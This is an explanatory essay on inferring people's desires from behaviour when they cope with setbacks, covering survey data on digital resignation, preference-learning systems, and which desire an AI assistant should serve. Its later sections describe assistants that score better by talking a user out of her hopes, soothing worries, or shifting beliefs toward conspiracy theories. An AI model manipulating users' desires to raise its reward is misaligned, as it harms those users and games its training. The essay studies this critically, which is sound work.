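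The argument that sensible explanations are longer is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. They support it with the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory. The results about degenerate explanations also assume a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be a single character.

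But simplicity fails even without the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given, the new explanation fits the behaviour equally well and is about as short. A learner guided only by behaviour and simplicity therefore can't tell whether Maria wants to win, or wants to lose and is consistently bad at losing.

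People seldom make this mistake about one another, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a learner needs some too. Their theorem rules out learning desires from behaviour alone, but a learner might still infer them from behaviour combined with a few good assumptions.

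### Is distancing a bias or a change of heart?

A designer can easily assume that Maria doesn't always choose the worst option. Coping is a harder case of the same problem, because each competing explanation describes something people really do.

After a run of bad luck, the distanced Maria acts as though winning were worth 15. A learner could explain this with a reward of 15 and a planner that takes the best option, or equally well with a reward of 20 and a planner that marks a goal down by a quarter after a setback. If the markdown is permanent, both explanations predict the same choice in every situation she could face from now on. But under the first she wants to win less than she used to, while under the second she wants to win as much as ever and has acquired a bias.

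No further choice by a person who is coping could settle whether to count her adapted desire as what she wants or as a distortion of it. Philosophers disagree about this even in cases where they know all the facts.

If the record begins after the setback, a learner that prefers simple explanations will favour the reward of 15, because that explanation needs no rule about setbacks. It will do so even for the resigned Maria, whose reward is not 15. Such a learner will therefore tend to take the results of coping at face value. If the record also includes her earlier games, both explanations need a rule about setbacks. The learner can attach it to the reward or to the planner, and neither version is obviously simpler.

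### People who hand over their data

Marketers have long made an inference like the learner's. They see people give up personal information in return for discounts and free services, and conclude that people think the exchange is worthwhile. Turow, Hennessy and Draper tested this conclusion in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, using a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users in early 2015.

Most people rejected such exchanges in principle. Ninety-one per cent disagreed that a discount made it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge, and 71 per cent disagreed that free wi-fi made it fair for a store to monitor what they did online. Only 21 per cent agreed on average with the three statements of this kind. Yet 43 per cent said they would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their grocery purchases in return for discounts.

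Turow and colleagues attribute much of this gap to resignation, which Draper and Turow later called *digital resignation*. In their survey, 58 per cent of people agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little, and the researchers counted these people as resigned. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues repeated the questions with 2,014 adults in 2022 for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies’ Use of Their Data* (2023). The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

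| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among everyone | 58% | 74% |
| Resigned, among those who accepted | 57% | 81% |
| Believed in such tradeoffs, among those who accepted | 32% | 50% |
| Accepted, among the resigned | 42% | 51% |
| Accepted, among everyone else | 44% | 34% |

Turow and colleagues argue that a person who gives up data is more likely to be resigned than to believe in the exchange. That is true in both surveys, but it doesn't show that people accept *because* they are resigned. In 2015, resigned people were no more likely than others to take the offer. Turow and colleagues report a correlation of −0.01 between resignation and accepting such offers, compared with 0.56 for belief in tradeoffs, and acknowledge that resigned people don't predictably give up their data. Resigned people made up most of those who accepted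 mainly because they made up most of the population.

In 2022 resigned people seem to have accepted more often. But the rise from 58 to 74 per cent may partly reflect changes to the survey. The second statement had changed from "come to accept" having little control to "come to believe" it, which is easier to agree with, and most people now answered online instead of by telephone. Resignation and belief in tradeoffs also overlap. Of those who accepted in 2022, 81 per cent fitted one description and 50 per cent the other, so at least 31 per cent fitted both. A person can want more control over their data, doubt that they will get it, and still think a discount is a fair exchange for it.

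Other objections concern the questions. The supermarket's offer was imaginary, so the surveys compare people's answers with their other answers, not with what they did. The statement that 91 per cent rejected mentions both a discount and secrecy, and people may have objected only to the secrecy. IAPP's *Are surveys asking the wrong questions* reports a complaint in the Daily Beast that researchers at the Annenberg School, where Turow works, didn't ask people how well they understood the benefits on offer.

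In 2015, people were less willing to accept the exchange when they were told more about it. Acceptance fell from 43 to 33 per cent when interviewers said that the supermarket would work out whether shoppers tended to buy low-fat food, and to 19 per cent when they said it would work out shoppers' racial or ethnic background.

The surveys therefore don't establish why people accept, but they do show that accepting is poor evidence of not caring. Suppose a woman looking at a cookie banner values keeping her data private at 10 and avoiding the effort of refusing at 1. She thinks that refusing has a 5 per cent chance of keeping her data private. Refusing would then gain her 0.5 on average, which is less than the effort is worth avoiding, so she clicks "accept". A learner that assumes refusal always works will infer that she values privacy at less than 1, when she values it at 10.

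### Is digital resignation coping?

The learner makes this mistake whether the woman's pessimism comforts her or is correct. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe resignation as a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it. If they are right, her belief needn't be distorted. She would then resemble the discouraged fox, who still wants the grapes and has judged his chances correctly. The 2015 survey offers some support, since people who knew more about marketing practices and the law were more likely to be resigned.

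Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016), in *Privacy cynicism*, treat a similar attitude as coping. They define privacy cynicism as uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust that make protecting oneself seem futile. They argue that people who worry about their data but want to use a service feel better if they can tell themselves that precautions are useless. This resembles wishful thinking, except that the comforting belief is pessimistic. *Why people don't demand data privacy* (The Conversation, 2025) describes an intentional numbness, closer to looking away, that keeps people from feeling overwhelmed.

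Evidence from Europe suggests that pessimism about privacy matters but is not universal. *Lower cynicism, not higher literacy, promotes protective behavior* (Respi, Gui and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 3,156 Italian internet users. Less cynical people did more to protect their privacy, while people who knew more about privacy did less. Cynicism could lead people to take fewer precautions, but people who take none also have a reason to decide that precautions are pointless. *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021) reports that people in a German survey by Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini did not consider protection entirely futile.

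The difference between coping and an accurate belief would matter to a learner if an effective privacy setting became available. Someone who had clicked "accept" only because refusing rarely worked should start using the setting once she found out that it worked. But someone who had comforted herself by believing that nothing works might never look at it, and the learner would count that as further evidence that she doesn't care about privacy.

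## Can an observer tell a lost desire from a suppressed one?

A woman who ignores a working privacy setting may have stopped caring about her privacy, or she may care as much as ever but have given up trying to protect it. In EMA's terms, the first is distancing and the second is resignation. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can't represent resignation, but one that allowed for coping could at least compare the two explanations.

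### Building coping into the inference

Such a learner would treat four things as hidden: how much the person values each outcome, how likely she thinks it is, which goals she intends to pursue, and which coping strategy she has used. A model such as EMA would specify how each strategy changes the other three after a setback. For every combination of starting values and strategy, the learner would run the model forward, calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be, and apply Bayes' rule:

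P(explanation | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | explanation) × P(explanation)

An explanation gains probability if it predicted the behaviour better than its rivals did.

Suppose Maria valued winning at 20 before she fell behind, has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and now leaves the game for something worth 5. Suppose also that she can only have used distancing, resignation or wishful thinking. EMA picks among these at random, so each starts with a probability of one third. Later, somebody mentions the score and the learner sees her face. The probabilities of leaving after distancing and wishful thinking come from the formula for noisy rationality with β = 1, and the other probabilities are invented.

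| Strategy | Chance that she leaves | Probability once she has left | Chance that she looks frightened when reminded | Probability if she also looks frightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distancing | 0.62 | 39% | 0.4 | 27% |
| Resignation | 0.95 | 60% | 0.7 | 73% |
| Wishful thinking | 0.01 | 1% | 0.4 | Under 1% |

Her departure almost rules out wishful thinking, which would have made her keener to play. It helps much less in distinguishing the other two explanations, so the learner needs a different kind of evidence.

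No published system does all of this, though some do the forward half, working out a person's feelings from what is already known about them. *CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to simulate a patient for nursing students to practise on. After each remark by the nurse, separate agents assess whether it matters to the patient, what it implies, whether the patient can cope with it and whether it fits the patient's values. The program then updates ten emotions. Its patient is invented and comes with a written profile, whereas a coping-aware learner would have to work back from a real person's behaviour.

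### Temptation and false belief

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes the closest system that does reason backwards from behaviour. From the route a simulated person takes through a small grid of streets to find lunch, the system jointly infers how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how strongly immediate pleasures tempt them, and whether they foresee the temptation. It models temptation as *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so nearer rewards keep more of their value.

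One walker sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the cafe, perhaps to avoid the doughnuts. But if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the second walker may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. A program that infers desires from such routes assigns a probability to each explanation. When people wrote their own explanations of the two routes, the three most common kinds were also the three that the program rated highest.

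In a third test, the walker ate doughnuts on two trips and took the long way to the cafe on another. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe. Without temptation in the model, it would have inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. Because they were almost evenly split, the program's agreement with them is weak evidence that it was right. Evans and colleagues also want a better standard than human judgement.

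The walker who prefers the cafe but eats doughnuts resembles a resigned Maria, because neither does what they would most like to have done. But the walker's tastes never change, and their beliefs change only in response to what they see. The program therefore cannot represent distancing, and could represent wishful thinking only as a false belief that the walker had from the start.

### Biases that reveal desires

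A bias can sometimes help an observer infer what someone wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a learner inferred their rewards. They used simulations because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly, and experimenters who ask people about it must assume how biases affect the answers.

When the learner knew the bias and had enough data, all but one type of bias had some strength at which the learner could infer rewards better than from a perfectly rational person. Optimism did best in the randomly generated environments. For example, in an icy grid with two prizes and a hole, a rational person near the hole moves away from it whichever prize they prefer. An optimist reveals their preference by heading straight for the prize they want.

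The optimism in these simulations is close to EMA's wishful thinking. The person multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(ω × value), where ω is the strength of the bias, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If ω is 0.05 and Maria's true chance of winning is 30 per cent, she would estimate it at 54 per cent if she valued winning at 20, but at 41 per cent if she valued it at 10. A learner that knew ω could infer from her forecast how much she wanted to win. This method may fail when the evidence of defeat is clear, as it was in Battleship.

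Resignation reveals less, because a fully resigned player leaves whether winning is worth 20 or 200 to her. Even with a correct model, a learner can't tell from her departure how much she values winning. The learner can only avoid concluding that she doesn't want to win.

A learner that assumed noisy rationality when the simulated people had other biases sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better. This is encouraging if the learner doesn't know how large EMA's changes should be, but it doesn't help if the learner can't tell distancing from resignation.

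Changes in behaviour can also provide information about desire. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of someone with two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they prefer, but someone who is still learning will tend to repeat an action that happened to produce the fruit they like. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, developed a method for inferring rewards from a few records made at different stages of learning.

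Other systems let the reward change. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a small neural network to estimate which of several goals someone is pursuing at each step, based on what has happened so far. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for finding the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. Either method might detect that Maria's behaviour changed when she fell behind. But both represent the change as a new reward, so a resigned Maria would look like someone who now wants something else.

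### When can behaviour identify both desires and beliefs?

Economists have studied the same problem under the name *dynamic discrete choice*, the analysis of decisions people make in sequence. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both fields and explain why behaviour alone is not enough to work out what someone wants. In a world with ten situations and two possible actions in each, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour supplies ten numbers, one for the chance of taking the first action in each situation. Their rewards, patience and beliefs about where each action leads add up to about 200 unknowns.

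An analyst therefore has to assume some of the answers. An analyst who knows what people want can infer their beliefs from their behaviour. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win their service games, and inferred from the direction of their serves how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. Desires can be inferred if the analyst knows people's beliefs and patience, as long as the reward for one action is also known in every situation. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues met this last condition by assuming that giving up on a story was worth zero.

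Coping makes it risky to assume that quitting is worth zero to someone. Quitting a painful pursuit brings relief, so it may be worth more than that. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change.

Another approach is to watch the same person in two settings. Cao and colleagues proved that if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two settings, an analyst can identify the rewards up to a constant. Removing an obstacle creates a second setting of this kind. But the method works only if the person's rewards are the same in both settings, and distancing may have changed them when the obstacle appeared.

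### Other sources of evidence

EMA's definitions suggest what an observer should expect to see in each case:

| Evidence | After distancing | After resignation | After wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before the obstacle | She tried to reach the goal | She tried to reach the goal | She tried, perhaps no harder than now |
| Behaviour after the obstacle has gone | She returns only for a better offer than before | She returns, if she notices and forms the intention again | She carries on |
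| Stated wishes | She wants it less | She wants it but has stopped trying | She wants it and overrates her chances |
| Emotion when reminded | Less hope and less fear | As much of both as before | More hope and less fear |
| Satisfaction on reaching the goal | Less than if she had not coped | Undiminished | Undiminished |

*Behaviour before the obstacle* can show whether the person had the desire in the first place. It can't distinguish distancing from resignation, because the earlier behaviour would be the same in both cases. It can also mislead, since people lose interest for reasons unrelated to the obstacle, and a single early measurement may have been high by chance.

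*Behaviour after the obstacle has gone* separates these two better. At good enough odds, playing is worthwhile for a resigned Maria but not for a distanced one. But a resigned person has stopped looking for ways to reach the goal, so she may be slow to notice a new one. Even if she notices, she may have made other commitments, like the pianist whose hand heals but who now has pupils who depend on him. Returning to the goal doesn't prove that the desire survived either, because it may have faded and then revived when the odds improved.

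Making the odds plain might expose wishful thinking, though removing an obstacle won't. Suppose Maria has turned down a sure 7 to play, and the learner can't tell whether she overrates her chances or wants to win very badly. It could offer her a choice between the sure 7 and a draw from a jar in which three of the ten balls win the same prize. If winning is worth 20 to her, the draw is worth 6, so she should now prefer the sure 7. If she turns it down again, winning is probably worth more than 23 to her. The test fails if she partly wants to win by skill.

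*Stated wishes* are often the easiest way to detect resignation, which may leave no trace of the desire in behaviour. Researchers detected digital resignation, for example, by asking people about it. Rewarding Maria for an accurate forecast of the result could also reveal wishful thinking. But people may conceal their wishes, like the women who deferred to their husbands in public and held secret picnics. They may also be sincerely wrong. Someone who underestimates how good success would feel will tell the learner that success doesn't matter much.

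*Emotional expression* can reveal both desire and belief. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) uses the term *reverse appraisal* for reasoning back from an event and a person's emotion to their mental state. If someone is surprised and happy to receive a gift, for instance, they probably wanted it and didn't expect it. EMA's 2004 rules would make the calculation exact. Under them, Maria's hope and fear divide the utility of winning in proportion to her believed chances of winning and losing, so

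utility = hope + fear, and believed chance = hope / (hope + fear)

After distancing, her hope is 4.5 and her fear 10.5, which gives a utility of 15 and a chance of 30 per cent. After wishful thinking, her hope is 9.5 and her fear 10.5, which gives a utility of 20 and a chance of 47.5 per cent. After resignation, her hope is 6 and her fear 14, which gives a utility of 20 and a chance of 30 per cent, the same as before she coped. If she had resigned herself, an observer could tell from her emotions that playing is still worth more to her than leaving, and from her departure that she had stopped trying.

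Nobody can measure real emotions this precisely, and their link to appraisals is loose. A resigned person may seem calm until something reminds her of the goal. Even strong emotion is ambiguous, because people can grieve for a career they no longer want back. Inferring emotions from actions alone is even harder. According to *Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (2022), an observer would need to know or infer the person's beliefs and goals over at least two steps, because emotions affect actions only through beliefs and goals.

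*Satisfaction on reaching the goal* can reveal a mistaken forecast, as it did for people who succeeded after a bad practice test. But it can't prove that a desire had survived, because people also enjoy presents they never wanted. If someone has refused a thing, the only way to measure her satisfaction with it is to give it to her anyway. A learner should therefore rely on this evidence only when the person has chosen to try the thing.

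### Can language models recognise appraisals and coping?

Much of this evidence is language. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 people's accounts of recent emotional events and their ratings of those events on 22 appraisal items. Five strangers read each of 500 accounts and guessed the writer's ratings, as did six language models. The strangers' normalised error was 0.389, compared with 0.365 for GPT-5.2 and 0.357 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what AI can now do.

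The models were weakest at judging who was responsible, how certain things were and how much control the writer had. EMA uses control to determine how a person will cope. The models also tended to miss hopefulness, which would help to separate wishful thinking from distancing. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and human readers were good at inferring whether an event was pleasant or helped someone's goals, but worse at inferring whether the person had accepted its consequences, the appraisal closest to resignation.

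When Sun and colleagues also gave the models the writers' own explanations of how they saw the event, all six predicted the appraisal ratings better. When the models had to rely on explanations they had generated themselves, five of the six did worse than with the story alone. This favours asking people for their reasons over guessing them. But the models were scored against the writers' own ratings, so a model with a perfect score would also reproduce anything the writers had talked themselves into.

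Recognising coping seems to be harder. In *Dealing with Controversy*, Troiano, Labat and colleagues (2024) had people play characters who respond to a provocative remark by attacking, making contact, keeping their distance or rejecting. The researchers assigned these strategies, which differ from EMA's categories, so they knew the right answers. Three readers all agreed on 42 of 100 texts, and were right about only 28 of those. The best classifiers scored about 0.55 out of 1 on F1, which combines how many cases a system finds with how often its labels are right.

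Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, studied real conversations in which people sought emotional support. Two trained annotators labelled 2,336 remarks for *defence mechanisms*, a clinical term for the ways people manage distress, often automatically, such as denial and rationalisation. Their agreement was 0.639 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* (2026) describes a later competition based on these remarks. The best of 21 teams reached an average F1 score of 0.420 across eight categories, where 1 is perfect.

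Systems in the competition labelled too many remarks as mature defences, such as humour and seeking support. These made up 52 per cent of the data, so a system could be right more than half the time by always choosing them. A learner with the same bias would mistake denial for healthy adjustment. The task is hard partly because, as Na and colleagues point out, clinicians identify defences from patterns across time and situations, which a single remark doesn't contain. *Coping in Crisis* (2026), which analyses posts written after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, similarly acknowledges that a tweet can't show why someone wrote it or how their coping changed over the following weeks.

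None of these studies tested whether a model can detect that someone still wants what they have given up. Even labelling every remark correctly would not be enough to detect this, because a person in denial about losing a job may or may not have wanted to keep it.

### Explaining away a refusal

A learner that expects coping can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a man turns down a promotion and the learner suspects that he secretly wants it. If he says he isn't interested, the learner infers denial. If he is calm, it infers that he is suppressing his feelings, and if he gets annoyed, it infers that the subject is painful for him. Each inference would be right about some people. But if every response counts as evidence of a suppressed desire, nothing he does can show that his refusal is sincere.

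If a learner's model gives a man the same probability of refusing a promotion whether or not he secretly wants it, then by Bayes' rule his refusals can't change the learner's estimate of whether he wants it. If the estimated probability that he does starts at 80 per cent, it will still be 80 per cent after a hundred refusals.

Simulations by Giles and Chan show that errors in both directions can badly mislead an observer. Their algorithm had to identify a person's reward from 25 possibilities, so a random guess would be right 4 per cent of the time. When it treated someone who was still learning as settled, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent, even after 181 demonstrations. It did about as badly when it treated a settled person as still learning. The simulated people were learning rather than coping, but an algorithm that assumes coping could likewise misread someone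 whose desires have never changed.

To avoid this, the learner has to decide in advance what a sincere refusal would look like. These observations should count against a suppressed desire:

- He refuses a real offer, knowing that the obstacle has gone and that accepting would be safe and easy.
- He gives the same answer in private, to someone who has no power over him.
- Reminders leave him unmoved on several occasions.
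- He showed no interest before the obstacle appeared, or has tried the thing and disliked it.
- His reasons fit his other choices, and he sticks to them when refusing costs him something.

Suppose the learner is 80 per cent sure that the man wants the promotion, and then makes the first three observations. Their probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 if he secretly wants it, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 if he doesn't. If the observations are independent given whether he wants it, the probability that he does falls to 27 per cent. It should fall less in practice, because a man who is good at hiding a wish might well produce all three.

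The learner must also limit how often it asks. If a man who doesn't want the promotion has a 10 per cent chance of giving in each time, ten requests will produce at least one "yes" about 65 per cent of the time. A learner that keeps asking until he agrees, and then takes his agreement as proof of what he really wants, is relying on evidence it created. It should count the earlier refusals too. While it is unsure, it can tell him once that the promotion is still open, which does little harm if he doesn't want it, whereas accepting the job on his behalf could do him a great deal of harm.

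## Which desire should an AI system serve?

Even if an AI system knew that a man had stopped wanting a promotion, it would still need a rule for how to act. It could base its actions on what he wants now, what he used to want, or something other than his wants, such as what would be good for him.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares several possible targets for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. One target is revealed preference, which Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt. People sometimes choose things that harm them. They also have preferences, some of which are malicious, about how others should live. Finally, preferences are adaptive. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they "mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for", and a system that serves those preferences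 may perpetuate the discrimination behind them.

The objection to inferring desires from behaviour is strongest when a system learns from whole groups. If women in some region seldom apply for loans because banks used to refuse them, a system that learns from their choices will offer them fewer loans. The objection is weaker when applied to one person. Dorsey and Eftekhari disagree about what adaptation explains, but both accept that a preference isn't suspect merely because it is adaptive.

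### One job-seeker and five targets

In an invented example, a bookkeeper named Ruth loses her job when her firm closes. She applies for 60 jobs in eight months, and every employer turns her down. She then stops applying and takes part-time work in her sister's shop. She says she is happy there and doesn't want to go back to an office. The AI assistant that manages her email and calendar finds an advertisement for a bookkeeping job that would suit her.

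| What the assistant serves | What it does about the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Her adapted desire | Keeps quiet and helps her with the shop |
| Her original desire | Drafts an application and urges her to send it |
| What she would want if informed and free of constraint | Works out whether she would want the job if she knew her real chances and nothing stood in her way |
| What she endorses on reflection | Helps her think about whether she is glad she stopped, and follows her conclusion |
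| A standard of well-being | Compares the office and the shop by income, health, company and so on, and promotes the better one |

The best argument for serving the *adapted desire* is that it is the one Ruth has. She will have to live with the result, and eight months of searching may have taught her things about office work that the assistant doesn't know. Serving current desires also prevents a system from holding people to values they have outgrown. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built a widely used AI system in 1956 and aligned it with their own values, which would now seem repressive. Freedman proposes collecting a small amount of new preference data from time to time and updating the system to match. But this method would update the system in the same way whether a society had become fairer or had got used to less.

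An assistant that serves Ruth's *original desire* doesn't treat her acquiescence as a reason to accept the employers' rejections. But it is hard to decide which desire was original. Before she wanted to be a bookkeeper she may have wanted to be a vet, and nobody thinks the assistant should steer her toward veterinary school. She may also have come to prefer the shop for reasons unrelated to the rejections.

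An assistant has more reason to serve an earlier desire if the person gave instructions about it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to forget the rule and order her a takeaway. Alice foresaw that she would change her mind and decided in advance what should happen. If Ruth had told her assistant in the first month not to let her give up, it would have some reason to remind her, but the assistant has only a record of what she once wanted.

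The third target combines two changes, correcting mistaken beliefs and removing constraints, that can lead to different advice. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 1 in 100 chance of getting the job, and her real chance is 1 in 8. Giving her the real figure corrects a mistake, and she may then want to apply. Removing constraints is more doubtful. If employers hired everyone who asked, Ruth would probably want an office job, but that is little help in deciding whether she should apply when employers reject most applicants.

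Better information may also leave her desire unchanged. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that informed preferences are a reasonable target when people are just learning what they like. But when someone adapts to oppressive circumstances, they argue, the new preference may be no better or worse informed than the old one, so we can't choose between them on that basis. Gabriel adds that a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want to harm themselves.

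*Reflective endorsement* leaves the decision to Ruth, but the standards she uses to reflect may have adapted too. It helps to know why she wanted office work. If she wanted the salary to pay for her son's training, and he has now qualified, she has a good reason to stop. If she enjoyed being good at something difficult, the shop may be a poor substitute. A ranking of the shop above the office leaves out these reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes "thick" models of value, which record people's reasons as well as their rankings. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope such models will distinguish a change that someone would endorse from one caused by outside pressure. They also point out that any attempt to correct preferences requires an outside judgement, for instance about what counts as full information. They describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few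 working examples.

A *standard of well-being* doesn't fall when Ruth expects less. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than about what it is rational to want, since most accept that health, security, education and relationships are part of it. But the office may pay better while the shop offers more company, and someone has to weigh pay against company. Even if the office would be better for her, that alone doesn't justify the assistant pushing her into it. Gabriel treats avoiding harm to people's interests as a limit on what AI systems may do. Within such limits, Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which can leave room for a person to direct the system themselves.

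### How a system can score well by lowering hopes

The choice of target also affects which behaviour training rewards. Suppose Ruth had started using the assistant while she was still applying, and its designers score it each month on how satisfied she is, out of 10. She rates her life at 3 while she is looking for work, and would rate it at 9 in an office job. With the assistant's help, she has a 5 per cent chance each month of finding one, which she would start at once and keep. The assistant could instead spend a month persuading her that the search is pointless. She would rate her life at 1 that month, but would then settle into the shop and rate it at 7 every month after.

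| Months the designers count | Total score for helping her apply | Total score for talking her out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 12 | 55.6 | 78 |
| 60 | 431 | 414 |

Over a year, the assistant scores far better by talking her out of it. Judged by the desire she started with, being in the shop would still count as 3, so talking her out of it would score only 34. Even without any hostile intention, the assistant will tend to learn to talk her out of it if it tries both approaches and training reinforces whatever scores well.

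Carroll and colleagues describe the same incentive in Alice's case. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up contented. The assistant has in effect given her emotion-focused coping, which reduced her distress without improving her health.

Ruth's figures also show why designers can't remove the incentive just by choosing a different period. Counting one month favours helping her, two months to about four years favours discouraging her, and anything longer favours helping her again. Carroll and colleagues find that a longer period gives a system time to change someone's desires and benefit from the change, but can also reveal harms that a short period misses. Clickbait, for example, attracts attention at first but loses trust over time.

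They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person's desires can change only once. A system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about if average satisfaction afterwards would be higher than anything the system could achieve without it. In Ruth's case, an office job is eventually worth more than contentment in the shop, so helping her is better over a long enough period. If her satisfaction in the shop could reach 9.5, then over any period longer than a month the assistant would do better by discouraging her.

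### A model in which desires can change

The usual model for these problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. They add θ, the person's state of mind, which includes whatever affects how they judge what happens. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

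T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the next situation is s′ and the next state of mind is θ′, if the system takes action a in situation s while the person is in state of mind θ. For any way of behaving, or policy, π, we can then ask how good it is by the standards of one fixed state of mind:

EU_θ(π) = expected total of R_θ when the system follows π

If one policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, the system should follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

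Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He would hate this now, so the first exposure scores −100. But it would turn him into a believer who likes such material, so each later exposure would score +100. If the system adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at the time, the total is positive by the third exposure. Most people would say that the believer's opinion shouldn't count, but we can't derive that from the scores, because the same scores could describe a man who dreads his first swimming lesson and then loves swimming. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a problem may not determine which desires a system should serve.

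They compare eight objectives. Each gives Ruth's assistant a different way to go wrong:

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | What could go wrong for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her satisfaction at each moment, by her desires at that moment | It talks her out of wanting a job |
| Final reward | The whole period, by the desires she ends up with | It does the same, and her earlier objections count for nothing |
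| Initial reward | The whole period, by the desires she had at the start | It keeps her applying after she has good reason to stop |
| Natural shifts reward | The whole period, by the desires she would have had without it | If she would have lost hope anyway, it serves her loss of hope |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her satisfaction at each moment, as long as her desires develop as they would have without it | It can't give her good news that would revive her interest |
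| Myopic reward | Her satisfaction at the next step only | It comforts her today in ways that discourage her over time |
| Privileged reward | One set of desires that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose the wrong one |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that none of her possible desires would count against | It may find nothing it is allowed to do |

An AI system that serves a person's initial desires can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate it if he became one. An assistant serving his initial desire would encourage him to write, which would change his desires, and then keep him writing while he suffered. Serving initial desires can also preserve an adapted desire. If Ruth's assistant had started work after she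 gave up, her "initial" desire would be to stay in the shop.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It first requires a policy to be *unambiguously desirable*, meaning that it is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve by the standards of one state of mind without making it worse by those of another. Suppose that Ruth's original and adapted desires are the only ones that matter, and that they score the assistant's options like this:

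| What the assistant does | By her original desire | By her adapted desire | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Sends applications in her name | 8 | −6 | No |
| Hides job advertisements from her | −2 | 1 | No |
| Mentions one opening, then drops the subject | 3 | 0 | Yes |

ParetoUD selects the last option, which seems right. But if the reminder bothered her even slightly, scoring −0.1 by her adapted desire, the assistant would have to keep quiet, however much the job might mean to her. In Bob's case, ParetoUD allows only doing nothing, because his present state of mind counts against any exposure, even if he might become a believer and enjoy it greatly.

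The main trade-off in Carroll and colleagues' analysis is between restricting a system to changes that are good by every standard, which often means it does nothing, and having its designers decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which risks their being wrong. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows every reward function and how desires change, so the difficulty can't come from ignorance of either.

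The model requires an action that counts as doing nothing, but it is hard to say what that would be for an assistant like Ruth's. If the assistant already sorts her email, it has to put the advertisement somewhere. Leaving it at the top of her inbox and filing it out of sight could both count as doing nothing.

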